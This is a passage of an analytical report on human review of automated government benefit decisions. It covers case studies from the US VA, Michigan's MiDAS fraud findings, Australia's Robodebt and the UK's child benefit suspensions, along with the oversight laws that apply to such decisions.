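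An agency can test for both problems by spending part of its review time on randomly chosen cases. Reviewers would check these the same way as the targeted cases, without knowing how each case was chosen. If they find errors in 10 percent of the targeted cases and 9 percent of the random ones, the targeting is barely better than choosing cases at random.

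## Whether a person's approval catches the machine's errors

Sampling finds faults only after the software has decided many claims. A more cautious agency could have an official approve each automated decision before it takes effect. This approval catches an error only if the official looks at the right documents, recognizes the error and acts on it. VA officials have long checked the work of colleagues and of software in this way, and the inspector general has examined how well they do it.

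### An authorizer with 85,300 approvals

In July 2024, someone complained to the inspector general's hotline that a senior representative who authorized disability awards at the Philadelphia regional office was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day.

The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General found that a senior representative authorized 85,311 claims in fiscal years 2022 through 2024, about 19 times the national average. The representative spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 21.1 minutes for other senior representatives.

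The auditors checked computer records of the documents the employee had opened, because some claims are simple and speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. In the first half of 2024, the employee authorized about 15,600 decisions but opened only 28 claim applications, six military separation documents and four forms appointing a representative. About 91 percent of the documents the employee opened were the written decisions awaiting approval. For about 300 decisions, the employee opened nothing.

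Reading the decision is a poor way to check it, because a reviewer cannot tell from the decision alone whether the right person signed the application or whether a colleague overlooked a condition the veteran claimed.

The auditors drew a random sample of 32 of these authorizations and found at least one error in 27. They estimated an error rate of 84 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 73 to 95 percent. Most of the errors did not affect payment, and more than half of the decisions had a procedural deficiency, such as a wrong label in the computer system. Four led to wrong payments. In one of these, an attorney with no authority to act for the veteran had signed the application, and the VA overpaid about $14,300. In another case, nobody had decided the sleep apnea part of a veteran's claim.

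The results show that authorizers can miss many errors when they approve decisions hastily. The auditors did not sample authorizers who worked at the usual pace, so the results do not show how many errors authorizers would catch if they reviewed decisions carefully.

Managers had noticed the employee's speed well before the complaint. In October 2023, the district director wrote that it was "not physically possible" to authorize so many claims and do the job properly. The office then limited the employee to eight to ten authorizations an hour, which left only six to eight minutes for each. The office did not check whether the employee had started opening the necessary documents.

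The office also benefited from the employee's output. Its goal for fiscal year 2024 was to complete about 62,000 claims. It completed 67,151, and the employee authorized 22,530 of them. Without those, the office would have missed its goal by more than 17,000. Officials who approve automated decisions could face similar pressure, particularly if the agency bought the software to shorten waiting times.

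### Why quality review passed the work

VBA's quality reviewers gave the employee a score of about 96.9 percent in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. They checked their usual three cases a month, which was less than 1 percent of the employee's work, and VBA officials thought that was too little. A team VBA assigned to study the case wrote that three cases a month suited an employee with 2,000 to 3,000 transactions, but this employee had completed more than 70,000.

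The small share of cases reviewed does not fully explain why reviewers missed the errors, because checking even three cases a month should reveal a very common error. If 84 percent of the authorizations contained an error that reviewers would recognize, all three cases would look correct in only about one month out of 244 (0.16³ ≈ 0.004). Reviewers should have found about 30 faulty cases among the 36 they checked in a year.

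If VBA scored whole cases, a score of 96.9 percent means the reviewers found about one faulty case. VBA may instead have scored each checklist question separately, which would produce a higher score. But even if every faulty case failed only one of the twelve questions, the score would have been about 93 percent. Unless the employee worked much more carefully outside the six months the auditors sampled, the reviewers probably missed errors or judged them more leniently than the auditors did.

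A senior VBA official suggested reviewing more cases for employees with very high output. This would help find less common errors, such as wrong payments, but would not help much with the kinds of errors that reviewers had failed to recognize in the cases they already had.

### Software as one very busy official

Like the Philadelphia employee, an automated system is a single decision-maker handling an enormous number of cases, so one recurring error can affect thousands of people. However, a person who approves a claim within seconds cannot have read the file, while software may have processed every document its rules require in that time.

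The auditors' most useful evidence was the record of which documents the employee had opened. VBA had analyzed the employee's work twice in 2024, but only for volume and speed. An agency that requires officials to approve automated decisions should likewise record which documents the software used and which ones the official opened before approving the decision.

A small program could staff real approval. Authorizing the 8,119 automated survivors' grants from the audited year at 21.1 minutes each would take about 2,860 hours, less than two full-time jobs. At 4.7 minutes each, it would take about 640 hours and might achieve very little. Approving the 7.5 million Swedish decisions that reuse an old income figure would take more than 2.6 million hours a year at the slower pace.

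Even a careful authorizer would not replace everything that automation removes. An authorizer without training in disability evaluation could notice that a survivor's letter lacked favorable findings or that payments began on the wrong date, but might not question whether pulmonary hypertension was the same disease as ordinary hypertension. The VA would need an approver who could also weigh the medical evidence.

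### Officials working from a faulty summary

Decision support gives the official a larger role. VA OIG's 2023 audit examined an early project that used a tool to produce summary sheets for high blood pressure claims. From December 2021 through September 2022, officials used the sheets in 183 claims from veterans who wanted a higher rating. The auditors examined two random samples of 30 claims each.

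They found faulty sheets in 11 claims from the first sample. The project's leaders then said they had changed the search software, and encouraged them to look at more claims. In the second sample, 17 of the sheets were faulty.

Some of the mistakes were easy to notice. One sheet dated a blood pressure reading to 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure. Missing information is harder to detect because the official sees nothing wrong on the sheet. In another case, a medical center had taken three readings on the same day, but the sheet listed only two. One of those two was high enough for an increase, and the official apparently relied on the sheet and granted it, although only one of the three readings was high enough.

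Every sheet warned officials that it was incomplete and that they had to check other sources. Officials still told the auditors there was a risk of deciding a claim from the sheet alone. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a computer's output. In the case with the missing reading, the official had the authority to reject the summary and access to the record that contradicted it, but the mistake still happened.

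The warning also undermined the purpose of the summary, because officials could check it only by searching all the records again, which would save little time. VBA reported that claims took 25.1 days with automation and 61.3 days with traditional processing. But its chief of quality sampling acknowledged that the automated claims might have moved faster because staff gave them priority.

The auditors found that 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong, and they mainly blamed the instructions given to officials. A project leader had written that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, although VBA's manual called for three readings in an examination. The project office asked the VA's lawyers about relying on a single reading, and the lawyers saw little legal risk, partly because the official had to review the whole file carefully anyway. The VA's health service gave a medical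 opinion that one reading was not enough.

The lawyers' answer relied too much on the official, because even a careful review of a file cannot supply a reading that nobody took. VBA later settled on three readings for all such claims. Its national reviewers then checked 35 automated cases that officials had decided using only one reading, and concluded that 27 needed correction.

VBA nevertheless maintained that there was "no direct link (or causation)" between the tool and the accuracy of decisions. The auditors' totals cannot show whether this is true. Of the 60 claims, 28 had faulty sheets and 16 had wrong decisions, so about seven would have had both by chance even if the sheets had no effect. The auditors also had no sample of claims decided without the tool. But the case with the missing reading makes VBA's position difficult to accept, because the official seems to have copied the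 sheet's omission into the decision.

### Reviewers who found no faults

VBA's local quality staff reviewed the summary sheets from 167 of the 183 claims and reported that all of them were accurate, including sheets that the auditors had found faulty. Project documents had mentioned accuracy problems as early as January 2022, but the project's leaders did not question the perfect score. A contractor later took over the reviews and found errors in all 37 sheets it had checked by January 2023.

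Chance cannot plausibly explain results of 100 percent and zero. The project's leaders could not explain the first result, although one suggested that the local reviewers lacked expertise in automation. The reviewers' method may have mattered more. A reviewer who starts with the sheet and confirms that each reading appears in the records will miss any reading that the software left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to search the records and write down the relevant readings before looking at the sheet.

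VBA's ordinary quality review covered the officials' final decisions, but by the end of the audited period it had checked only three of the 183 and found no errors. With 27 percent of decisions wrong, three random cases would all be correct about 39 percent of the time, so this result provided almost no reassurance.

### More decisions returned to staff

The VA has since expanded its automated support to many more conditions. By April 2026, it was using the Automated Decision Support tool for about 50,000 decisions a month. In November 2026, Hogan investigated the effects for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, and reported that the share of disputed decisions that senior officials sent back had risen from 23 to 35 percent. KSL also carried the investigation.

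Besides summarizing, the tool now assesses whether a claim has enough evidence for a decision and orders a medical examination if it does not. If the tool wrongly finds the evidence sufficient, the official may receive a claim without an examination that the VA was legally required to provide. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. The VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an asthma examination, and the judge sent the claim back.

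Individual cases like this show that errors can get past an official, but not how often. American Legion reviewers who visited three VA offices in 2025 heard similar complaints from employees, who said the tool often missed details. Their accounts are worth investigating because they work with the tool every day, but they are more likely to remember the summaries that caused trouble than the ones that were right.

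The VA denies that the tool causes errors and points to the fourfold rise in disputed denials. Its spokesperson did not address the reporters' point that the share of decisions sent back had also risen. The VA counted 329,000 recorded evidence errors in 2026. Even if disputes had quadrupled since fiscal year 2021, the same number of errors per dispute would have produced about 264,000.

Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was improving. The VA's accuracy rate was close to 94 percent, the highest in two years but below its target of 96 percent. The improvement does not necessarily conflict with the rise in returned decisions, because the accuracy rate comes from a sample that includes undisputed decisions, while senior reviewers see only those that veterans disputed.

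That choice is one reason the figures cannot isolate the software's effect. Veterans or their lawyers may have become better at identifying decisions worth disputing, which would raise the share sent back even if the original decisions were no worse. Senior reviewers may also have become stricter. Either change could have affected claims with and without the tool, and the published totals combine both kinds of claims. The totals do not justify the certainty of an attorney who told The Beam there could be "no doubt" that the tool contributed to errors, though he may be right.

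Because the VA introduced the tool gradually, it could compare how the number of returned decisions changed after the tool began to handle a condition with how it changed over the same period for conditions the tool did not yet cover. The tool would be an unlikely cause if returns rose equally for both, but the spokesperson's explanation would be much harder to defend if they rose mainly where the VA had introduced the tool.

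### The evidence behind human oversight rules

Governments in many countries require or recommend human oversight of automated decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on the subject. Green focused on the judgment a person makes when a system produces a prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

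Green's main objection is that policymakers have assumed people can oversee algorithms without showing that they can. The policies seldom cited evidence that oversight had the intended effect, and the few that discussed research usually raised the concern that people would rely too heavily on the computer. Green reviewed studies of how people work with algorithms and concluded that the great majority suggested people could not reliably do the tasks the policies assigned them.

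The second objection is that ineffective oversight can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a poor system because it expects officials to catch the errors, and then blame those officials when they do not. The hypertension project came close to the first of these problems, because its software left out relevant evidence and the VA relied on a warning that officials had to find the rest themselves.

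This criticism applies more strongly to predictions than to decisions about existing facts. Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime or a child is at risk of abuse. The official cannot look up the correct answer and has little evidence to check the computer's prediction against. A survivor's claim mostly concerns existing facts. The official can check whether the death certificate names the disease that the software used, so approval is more likely to catch errors, provided that the official opens the certificate.

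Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, rather than let the algorithm decide alone. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would delay useful software, and public reviewers might not have the expertise to judge the evidence. Requiring evidence is reasonable even without public approval, because an agency that relies on officials to correct its software should know how often they do so.

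### Fifteen years of random review at the appeals board

The best evidence on whether a second look improves VA decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges decide claims that veterans have appealed. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

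*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this selection as a natural experiment. Because chance determined which drafts the lawyers reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should otherwise have been alike. If review had worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court above the Board should have overturned or returned fewer of them. Across nearly 600,000 cases, review had no appreciable effect on either outcome, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large improvement.

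They attributed the failure to the program's two purposes. The lawyers were supposed to correct errors, but their findings also determined the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so recording more errors made the Board look worse. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, says that the Board reported accuracy of 91 to 95 percent for over a decade. The reviewers therefore counted errors in fewer than a tenth of the drafts, and correcting all of those errors would have left the other drafts unchanged.

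When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This shows that the lawyers and the court were applying very different standards. The share of all passed decisions that were wrong may be lower, because veterans usually appeal when they think they have a good case.

The experiment may have underestimated the benefit of the review program. Judges may have written all their drafts more carefully because the lawyers might review any of them. That would have improved the reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally, so comparing the two groups would not detect it. Software would not become more careful for this reason, although the people who write its rules might.

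Some of the same problems persisted after the study. *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (Curda 2023), testimony by a GAO director, explains that reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable." Judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and the Board did not monitor whether judges corrected the errors. Over three fiscal years, the court sent back about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

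Judges are supposed to exercise independent judgment, which is a reason to let them overrule a reviewer. That reason does not apply to software, so if an official objects to an automated grant, the agency can hold the payment until someone resolves the objection. The agency should also keep the official's performance rating separate from the software's published accuracy rate, so that nobody has an incentive to let errors pass.

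### When officials overrule the software

Officials can also replace a correct result with a wrong one, as some did when they overrode the VA's rating software. VA OIG's 2026 audit estimated that officials overrode the software's warnings or results 50,800 times from April through September 2024, and that they should not have done so in about 5,200 of those cases.

In one case, a veteran was entitled to a temporary 100 percent rating for six months, followed by a 10 percent rating. An official overrode a warning, ordered an unnecessary medical examination and continued the 100 percent rating. As a result, the VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000 and spent another $490 on the examination.

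Officials were much less reliable with some warnings than with others. About 480 of the 660 overrides of warnings about medical reexaminations were unwarranted, compared with about 4,700 of the 25,900 about rating the same symptoms twice. In the three categories where the auditors found no unwarranted overrides, they sampled only 46 of an estimated 24,100. In one of those categories, they examined ten of about 11,400. If ten randomly chosen overrides are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

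VBA's own reviewers found a lower accuracy rate for one of those categories. In fiscal year 2025, they examined overrides, focusing on the calculator that proposes disability ratings, and judged about 64 percent accurate. The auditors had accepted all 24 overrides they sampled from that calculator. If the true figure were 64 percent, a random sample of 24 would almost never be entirely correct. The two groups may have looked at different kinds of overrides or disagreed about what made one accurate.

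In January 2018, VBA assigned its quality teams to check overrides regularly. It withdrew the review procedures in February 2019 and the duty itself in July 2020. Staff had found the override data difficult to sort, and most of the overrides they checked were correct. That is a reasonable argument for checking fewer overrides, but not for stopping. One office still had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review when the auditors visited. VBA has agreed to bring back regular reviews with feedback for individual officials, and plans to finish a new monitoring tool by the end of 2026.

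The audit is still fairly encouraging about human judgment. If its estimates are right, officials made about nine justified overrides for each unjustified one. But the auditors examined only cases in which officials disagreed with the software. They did not look for cases in which officials accepted a result they should have rejected, which is the kind of mistake that requiring approval is mainly supposed to prevent.

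### How good an approver has to be

Whether approval reduces errors depends on how often the official corrects wrong results and how often the official spoils right ones. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the official corrects and *s* the share of its correct results that the official makes wrong. The error rate after approval is then:

**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s**

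Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and gets 5 percent of them wrong, roughly the best estimate for wrong payments in the survivors' program. The table shows how three hypothetical officials would change the number of errors from 500.

| Official | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents: corrects 60 percent of errors, spoils 1 percent of correct results | 300 | 95 | 295 |
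| Approves almost everything: corrects 5 percent, spoils 0.1 percent | 25 | about 10 | about 485 |
| Intervenes often on weak grounds: corrects 30 percent, spoils 4 percent | 150 | 380 | 730 |

At a 5 percent error rate, the software produces 19 correct results for each wrong one, so the official reduces the number of errors only if *c* is more than 19 times *s*. If better software lowers the error rate to 1 percent, *c* must be more than 99 times *s*. An official who used to improve the results could then make them worse without being any less careful. The formula doesn't account for the size of each error, so an agency might still want an official to approve claims in which a mistake would be especially serious.

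An agency can measure how often officials catch errors, and how often they introduce errors into correct claims, by adding test claims to their normal work. Some test claims would contain known errors, others would be correct, and the agency would make sure that none led to a payment. The errors should include omissions, such as a missing blood pressure reading, as well as obvious mistakes, such as a date in 1902. If officials caught half of 60 planted errors, the agency could estimate their detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. It would need many more correct claims to measure the second rate, because even 1 percent can matter.

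The officials should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are part of them. Managers should give them the usual time per claim, because a test that allows an hour per claim would reveal little about approvals made in 4.7 minutes.

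## Whether grants can be reviewed less than denials and debts

An agency that cannot carefully approve every automated decision might reserve careful approval for decisions that could hurt the claimant. In the VA's survivors' program, for example, software may grant a claim alone, but only an official may refuse one. Finnish law similarly exempts grants from a condition about appeals that it sets for other automated decisions.

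### The case for checking grants less

A widow who is entitled to a benefit and doesn't get it may fall behind on her rent, while a wrong grant costs the government an amount it can easily afford. Wrong refusals can also last longer, because an agency can stop a wrong grant as soon as it discovers the mistake, but a claimant who believes a wrong refusal may never ask again. Every extra check before payment also delays the money for people who qualify.

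Automation may also reach people who would otherwise get nothing. The Veterans Benefits Administration told the VA's inspector general that survivors of totally disabled veterans do not need to file a formal claim to receive its oldest automated grants. If officials had to approve each of these grants, some survivors might wait a long time for money they did not know they could get.

The argument can hold even if grants contain more errors than refusals. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 grants and 20 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and the agency considers a wrong refusal four times as harmful as a wrong grant. The wrong refusals cause 80 units of harm and the wrong grants 50, so reviewers who are equally good at finding both kinds of error should start with the refusals. But if a wrong grant is twice as harmful as the agency assumed, the wrong grants cause 100 units of harm and the grants should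 be reviewed first.

### How a grant can hurt the claimant

A grant settles several questions, including when payments start, how much they are and whether the claimant gets any additional amounts. Software that starts a widow's payments three months late has in effect refused her three months of benefit. It also refuses part of a claim if it leaves out the extra amount for a caregiver, one of the faults in the VA's automated grants. The VA's rule that only officials refuse claims therefore covers whole claims but not their parts. A stricter rule would let software grant a claim on its own only if it awarded everything the evidence might support, and would send all other claims to staff.

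An agency cannot assume that its mistakes mostly favor claimants. In the UK, mistakes by public bodies led to underpayments of £1.2 billion and overpayments of £1 billion in 2024–25, according to *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a press release from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on benefits run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). These totals do not separate staff errors from software errors.

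A grant can also turn into a debt. A survivor who has spent $22,692 that the VA should not have paid would struggle to return it, and even if the VA never asked for it back, she would lose a monthly income she had counted on. Sometimes an agency treats a correct payment as a debt. Because of its own flawed guidance, the DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid and pursued some of them for the money. It has promised to correct their cases.

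Appeals are unlikely to expose errors in grants, since claimants rarely contest decisions in their favor. Comparing the error rates of grants and refusals does not settle whether grants need less review, because staff get the harder claims. If the software wrongly passes a simple claim to staff, who then grant it, the claimant waits unnecessarily, but neither error rate includes the mistake.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

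Michigan provides an unusually large comparison of adverse decisions made with and without an official. Its unemployment agency launched the MiDAS computer system in late 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and accused claimants of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the original amount. Until August 2015, the software could make a fraud finding with no official involved.

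The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results separately for the two groups.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent | 34,200 |
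| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent | 9,900 |

A higher figure of 93 percent still circulates from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported on an earlier stage, when the state had checked only some of the cases.

The agency did not explain how the computer program chose which cases to refer to investigators, so the table does not show that investigators halved the error rate. They may have added very little if the program referred the cases with the strongest evidence, or done more good than the table suggests if it referred the most doubtful ones.

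Even when an investigator was involved, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later judged more than two in five of its findings wrong. Its interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, it had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Averaging can make someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter appear to have been working while claiming benefits. An investigator who accepted the average would repeat the computer's mistake.

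A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing. Fraud requires intent, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency found that in most of the reversed cases claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. These overpayments, which came before the fraud accusations, are the strongest evidence in the Michigan case against ignoring wrong grants, although the accusations and penalties caused most of the harm.

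Michigan claimants accused of fraud had strong reason to appeal, but appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total. FOX 17 reports that when judges did hear appeals, they upheld the state's misrepresentation findings only 8 percent of the time. If so few people challenge an accusation of fraud, an agency should not rely on appeals to correct its denials either.

### Income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme

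Australia's government averaged income over much longer periods in its debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia describes the scheme in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks because each fortnight's income affected that fortnight's payment. The system divided a person's pay from tax records evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

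Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the other half. Spread over 26 fortnights, that pay averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would therefore infer A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the student had truthfully reported none. An expert who examined averaging for the royal commission on Robodebt wrote in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

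For years before Robodebt, the government had compared benefit records with tax data, but a mismatch led to a debt only after an official had examined the file. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. Under Robodebt, the system automatically sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not answer or sent too little evidence, the system treated the average as correct and sent a second letter demanding repayment.

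The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved. Many people had trouble finding payslips and bank statements that old. An official who examined the file might have noticed that the student's job had ended before the benefits began, but the automated process left the student to prove it.

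Returning the decisions to officials would not have made the method lawful. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits, lists a manual version among the scheme's early forms. The court declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's income had been steady. That declaration applies no matter who or what made the decision.

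The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals cover debts without a proper legal basis, and some of those people may have been overpaid, so the totals don't give an error rate to compare with Michigan's. About 202,000 other people in the class action had debts that the government had mostly calculated from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. The judge thought their claims for compensation were weak.

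By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government neither appealed to a court nor stopped using the method. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, observed that the system's coded rules would stay in place until people changed them. An outside check also failed when the national ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled that inquiry.

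### The UK's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. HMRC told the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, that its staff, not software, had decided to suspend the payments. The auditor's report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) therefore concerns human decisions that relied on a computer match.

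HMRC tested the method in 2024. The Home Office compared the records of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants with airline data and told HMRC which of them seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the airline data had flaws, such as including canceled trips and missing the return of people who flew out and came home by ferry. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and removed claimants who still appeared to have a job in the UK.

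HMRC dropped that first check when it expanded the exercise in August 2025. According to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, 2025), HMRC left it out of about 23,500 enquiries "to streamline the process". *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), another ministerial answer, says staff made the decision at an operational level. The National Audit Office found that HMRC moved the check to the end of the process because the experienced staff were not yet available and HMRC thought the check required too much judgment for the temporary staff who replaced them.

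HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then gave the parent a month to prove that they lived in the UK. For travel to most European countries, parents received an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office search had also grown to cover the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion began.

The auditors compared the results of the test with those of the expansion as of April 2026.

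| Result | 2024 test | 2025 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13 percent), before any suspension | 5,327 (22 percent), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34 percent) | 8,829 (37 percent) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54 percent) | 9,010 (38 percent) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3 percent) |

The chair of the Treasury Committee called dropping the payroll check a "costly error" in BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, but that error accounts for only part of the harm. If HMRC had cleared those 5,327 families in advance, it would still have suspended payments to 8,829 eligible families, almost half of the remaining families whose payments it stopped. Even in the test, which HMRC regarded as a success, nearly four in ten of the families who lost their payments were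 eligible.

Neither group of results is exact. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, some of whom may have qualified. It also began letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the auditors thought this had probably made the check easier to pass.

According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39 percent, as ineligible by July 27, 2026. In Northern Ireland, where people can fly out from Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

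The letter also shows that early results can mislead. In November 2025 only 8 percent of closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, because HMRC had settled the eligible families' cases first. By February the figure was 41 percent. Someone judging the exercise in November would have concluded that the travel data were almost always wrong.

HMRC restored the payroll check in October 2025, apologized and reinstated payments with arrears. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave parents a month to respond before suspending payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July involved ineligible claimants. Many eligible parents therefore still receive letters, but they can keep their payments while they respond.

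### Delay, proof and harm that refunds cannot undo

From the start, HMRC could have afforded to wait a month before stopping payments. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at the 2026–27 rates, or about £195 a month. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had received an extra month at that rate, and HMRC had recovered none of it, the delay would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved. More than 14,000 eligible families would have had a month to answer before losing any money.

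An agency can sometimes reverse a wrong suspension within weeks, but repaying the money does not always repair the damage. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the royal commission noted people took out loans, used credit cards or drew on their retirement savings to pay Robodebts. Refunding the debt alone would not cover the interest on a loan. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and the judge wrote that many documented deaths were connected to the debts.

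In both Australia and the UK, the agency assumed the computer's result was right if the person didn't reply. Neither agency had shown that the result was nearly always right in such cases, which would have made the assumption reasonable. A parent might not have understood a 73-question form, and a former student might no longer have had the payslips. HMRC could clear 5,327 families using payroll records it already held, so it had asked them to disprove something its own files contradicted.

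Before accusing someone because of a computer match, an official should check the agency's own records, and before taking money away, the official should have evidence beyond the match. Naming an official as the decision-maker is not enough for a debt or a suspension, because Michigan's investigators and HMRC's staff took part in thousands of wrong decisions. Some of the Michigan investigators had relied on the same averaged wages as the computer.

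A wrong grant differs from a wrong denial or debt because the agency can choose not to make the claimant repay the money. If the agency made the mistake and the claimant was honest, it can end the payments after fair notice and write off what it overpaid. This policy would do much to justify lighter review of grants. It would not help people whose grants were too small, so the agency would still have to look for underpayments.

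### Why these error rates do not carry over to grants

The programs in Michigan, Australia and the UK all looked for people who should not have received money. Such people are usually a small minority, so even a fairly accurate search can produce mostly false accusations. In HMRC's test on a sample of 200,000 people, the matches it investigated included 1,938 eligible people, about 1 percent of all the eligible people in the sample. But they made up 46 percent of those matches, because the search found only 2,245 ineligible people.

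For grants, the same arithmetic tends to hide errors. If 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 9,500 are entitled to it, software that grants all 9,500 valid claims and 50 of the 500 bad ones will have made 50 wrong grants out of 9,550. That is an error rate of about 0.5 percent, even though the software misses one bad claim in ten. If word of this spreads and the next 10,000 applications include 5,000 bad claims, the same software will make 500 wrong grants out of 5,500, or about 9 percent.

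A low error rate among grants may be due more to honest applicants than to good software. An agency that wants to review grants lightly should also measure how often the software accepts claims it should reject. The agency can do this by running invented claims through the software.

None of the three cases includes a sample of ordinary grants, so they cannot show that software does a poor job of granting benefits or that light review of grants is safe. VA OIG's audit sampled grants but no refusals. To find out which decisions need more review, the VA would have to randomly sample both grants and refusals and count the money that eligible survivors lost in each, including months of payment and extra amounts missing from claims it had granted.

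## What different laws require

Some laws require an official to take part in every automated decision, while others let software decide alone if the agency tests, documents and monitors it. The laws also differ in which systems they cover, and several would not cover the VA's software for survivors' benefits.

### The US principle against end-to-end automation

The US Congress dealt with automated VA claims most directly in the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Section 701(b) gave the VA 180 days to send Congress a five-year plan for modernizing the Veterans Benefits Administration's computer systems. The plan had to describe how the VA intended to incorporate nine principles.

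One of these is that automation of claims analysis or decisions "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation." Another is that VA employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and grant benefits. Others are that automation should make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that it should not weaken due process or the duty to notify claimants, or reduce VBA's workforce.

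The VA's lawyers concluded that the law would not stop the VA from automatically processing and paying certain survivors' benefits, although letting software grant a widow's claim without an official seems to conflict with the first two of these principles. According to VBA's response to VA OIG, on August 3, 2022, a week before the act became law, the lawyers described the principles as "aspirational and permissive," because Congress had written "should" and not "must." They also noted that the section required the VA only to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles.

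The history of the wording gives them some support. In May 2022 the House considered the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, which presented its principles for automation as the "sense of Congress," a form legislators use for opinions without legal force. When Congress put such principles into the PACT Act, it kept the word "should." But it also required the VA to describe in a plan how it would incorporate them, which is hard to do for a principle the agency has decided not to follow.

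VBA also pointed to its older automatic grants to survivors of totally disabled veterans. Congress had written that process, which needs no formal claim, into law before the PACT Act, so it did not object to all automatic payments. But a law that removes the need for an application does not necessarily remove the need for an official, who could still open the file and grant the benefit. The 8,119 grants in the inspector general's audit also all began with an application, so the earlier law does little to justify them.

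The lawyers were probably right that section 701(b) is not a ban. But if the VA's only duty was to describe its approach, the description had to be accurate and reasonably complete.

### What the VA told Congress

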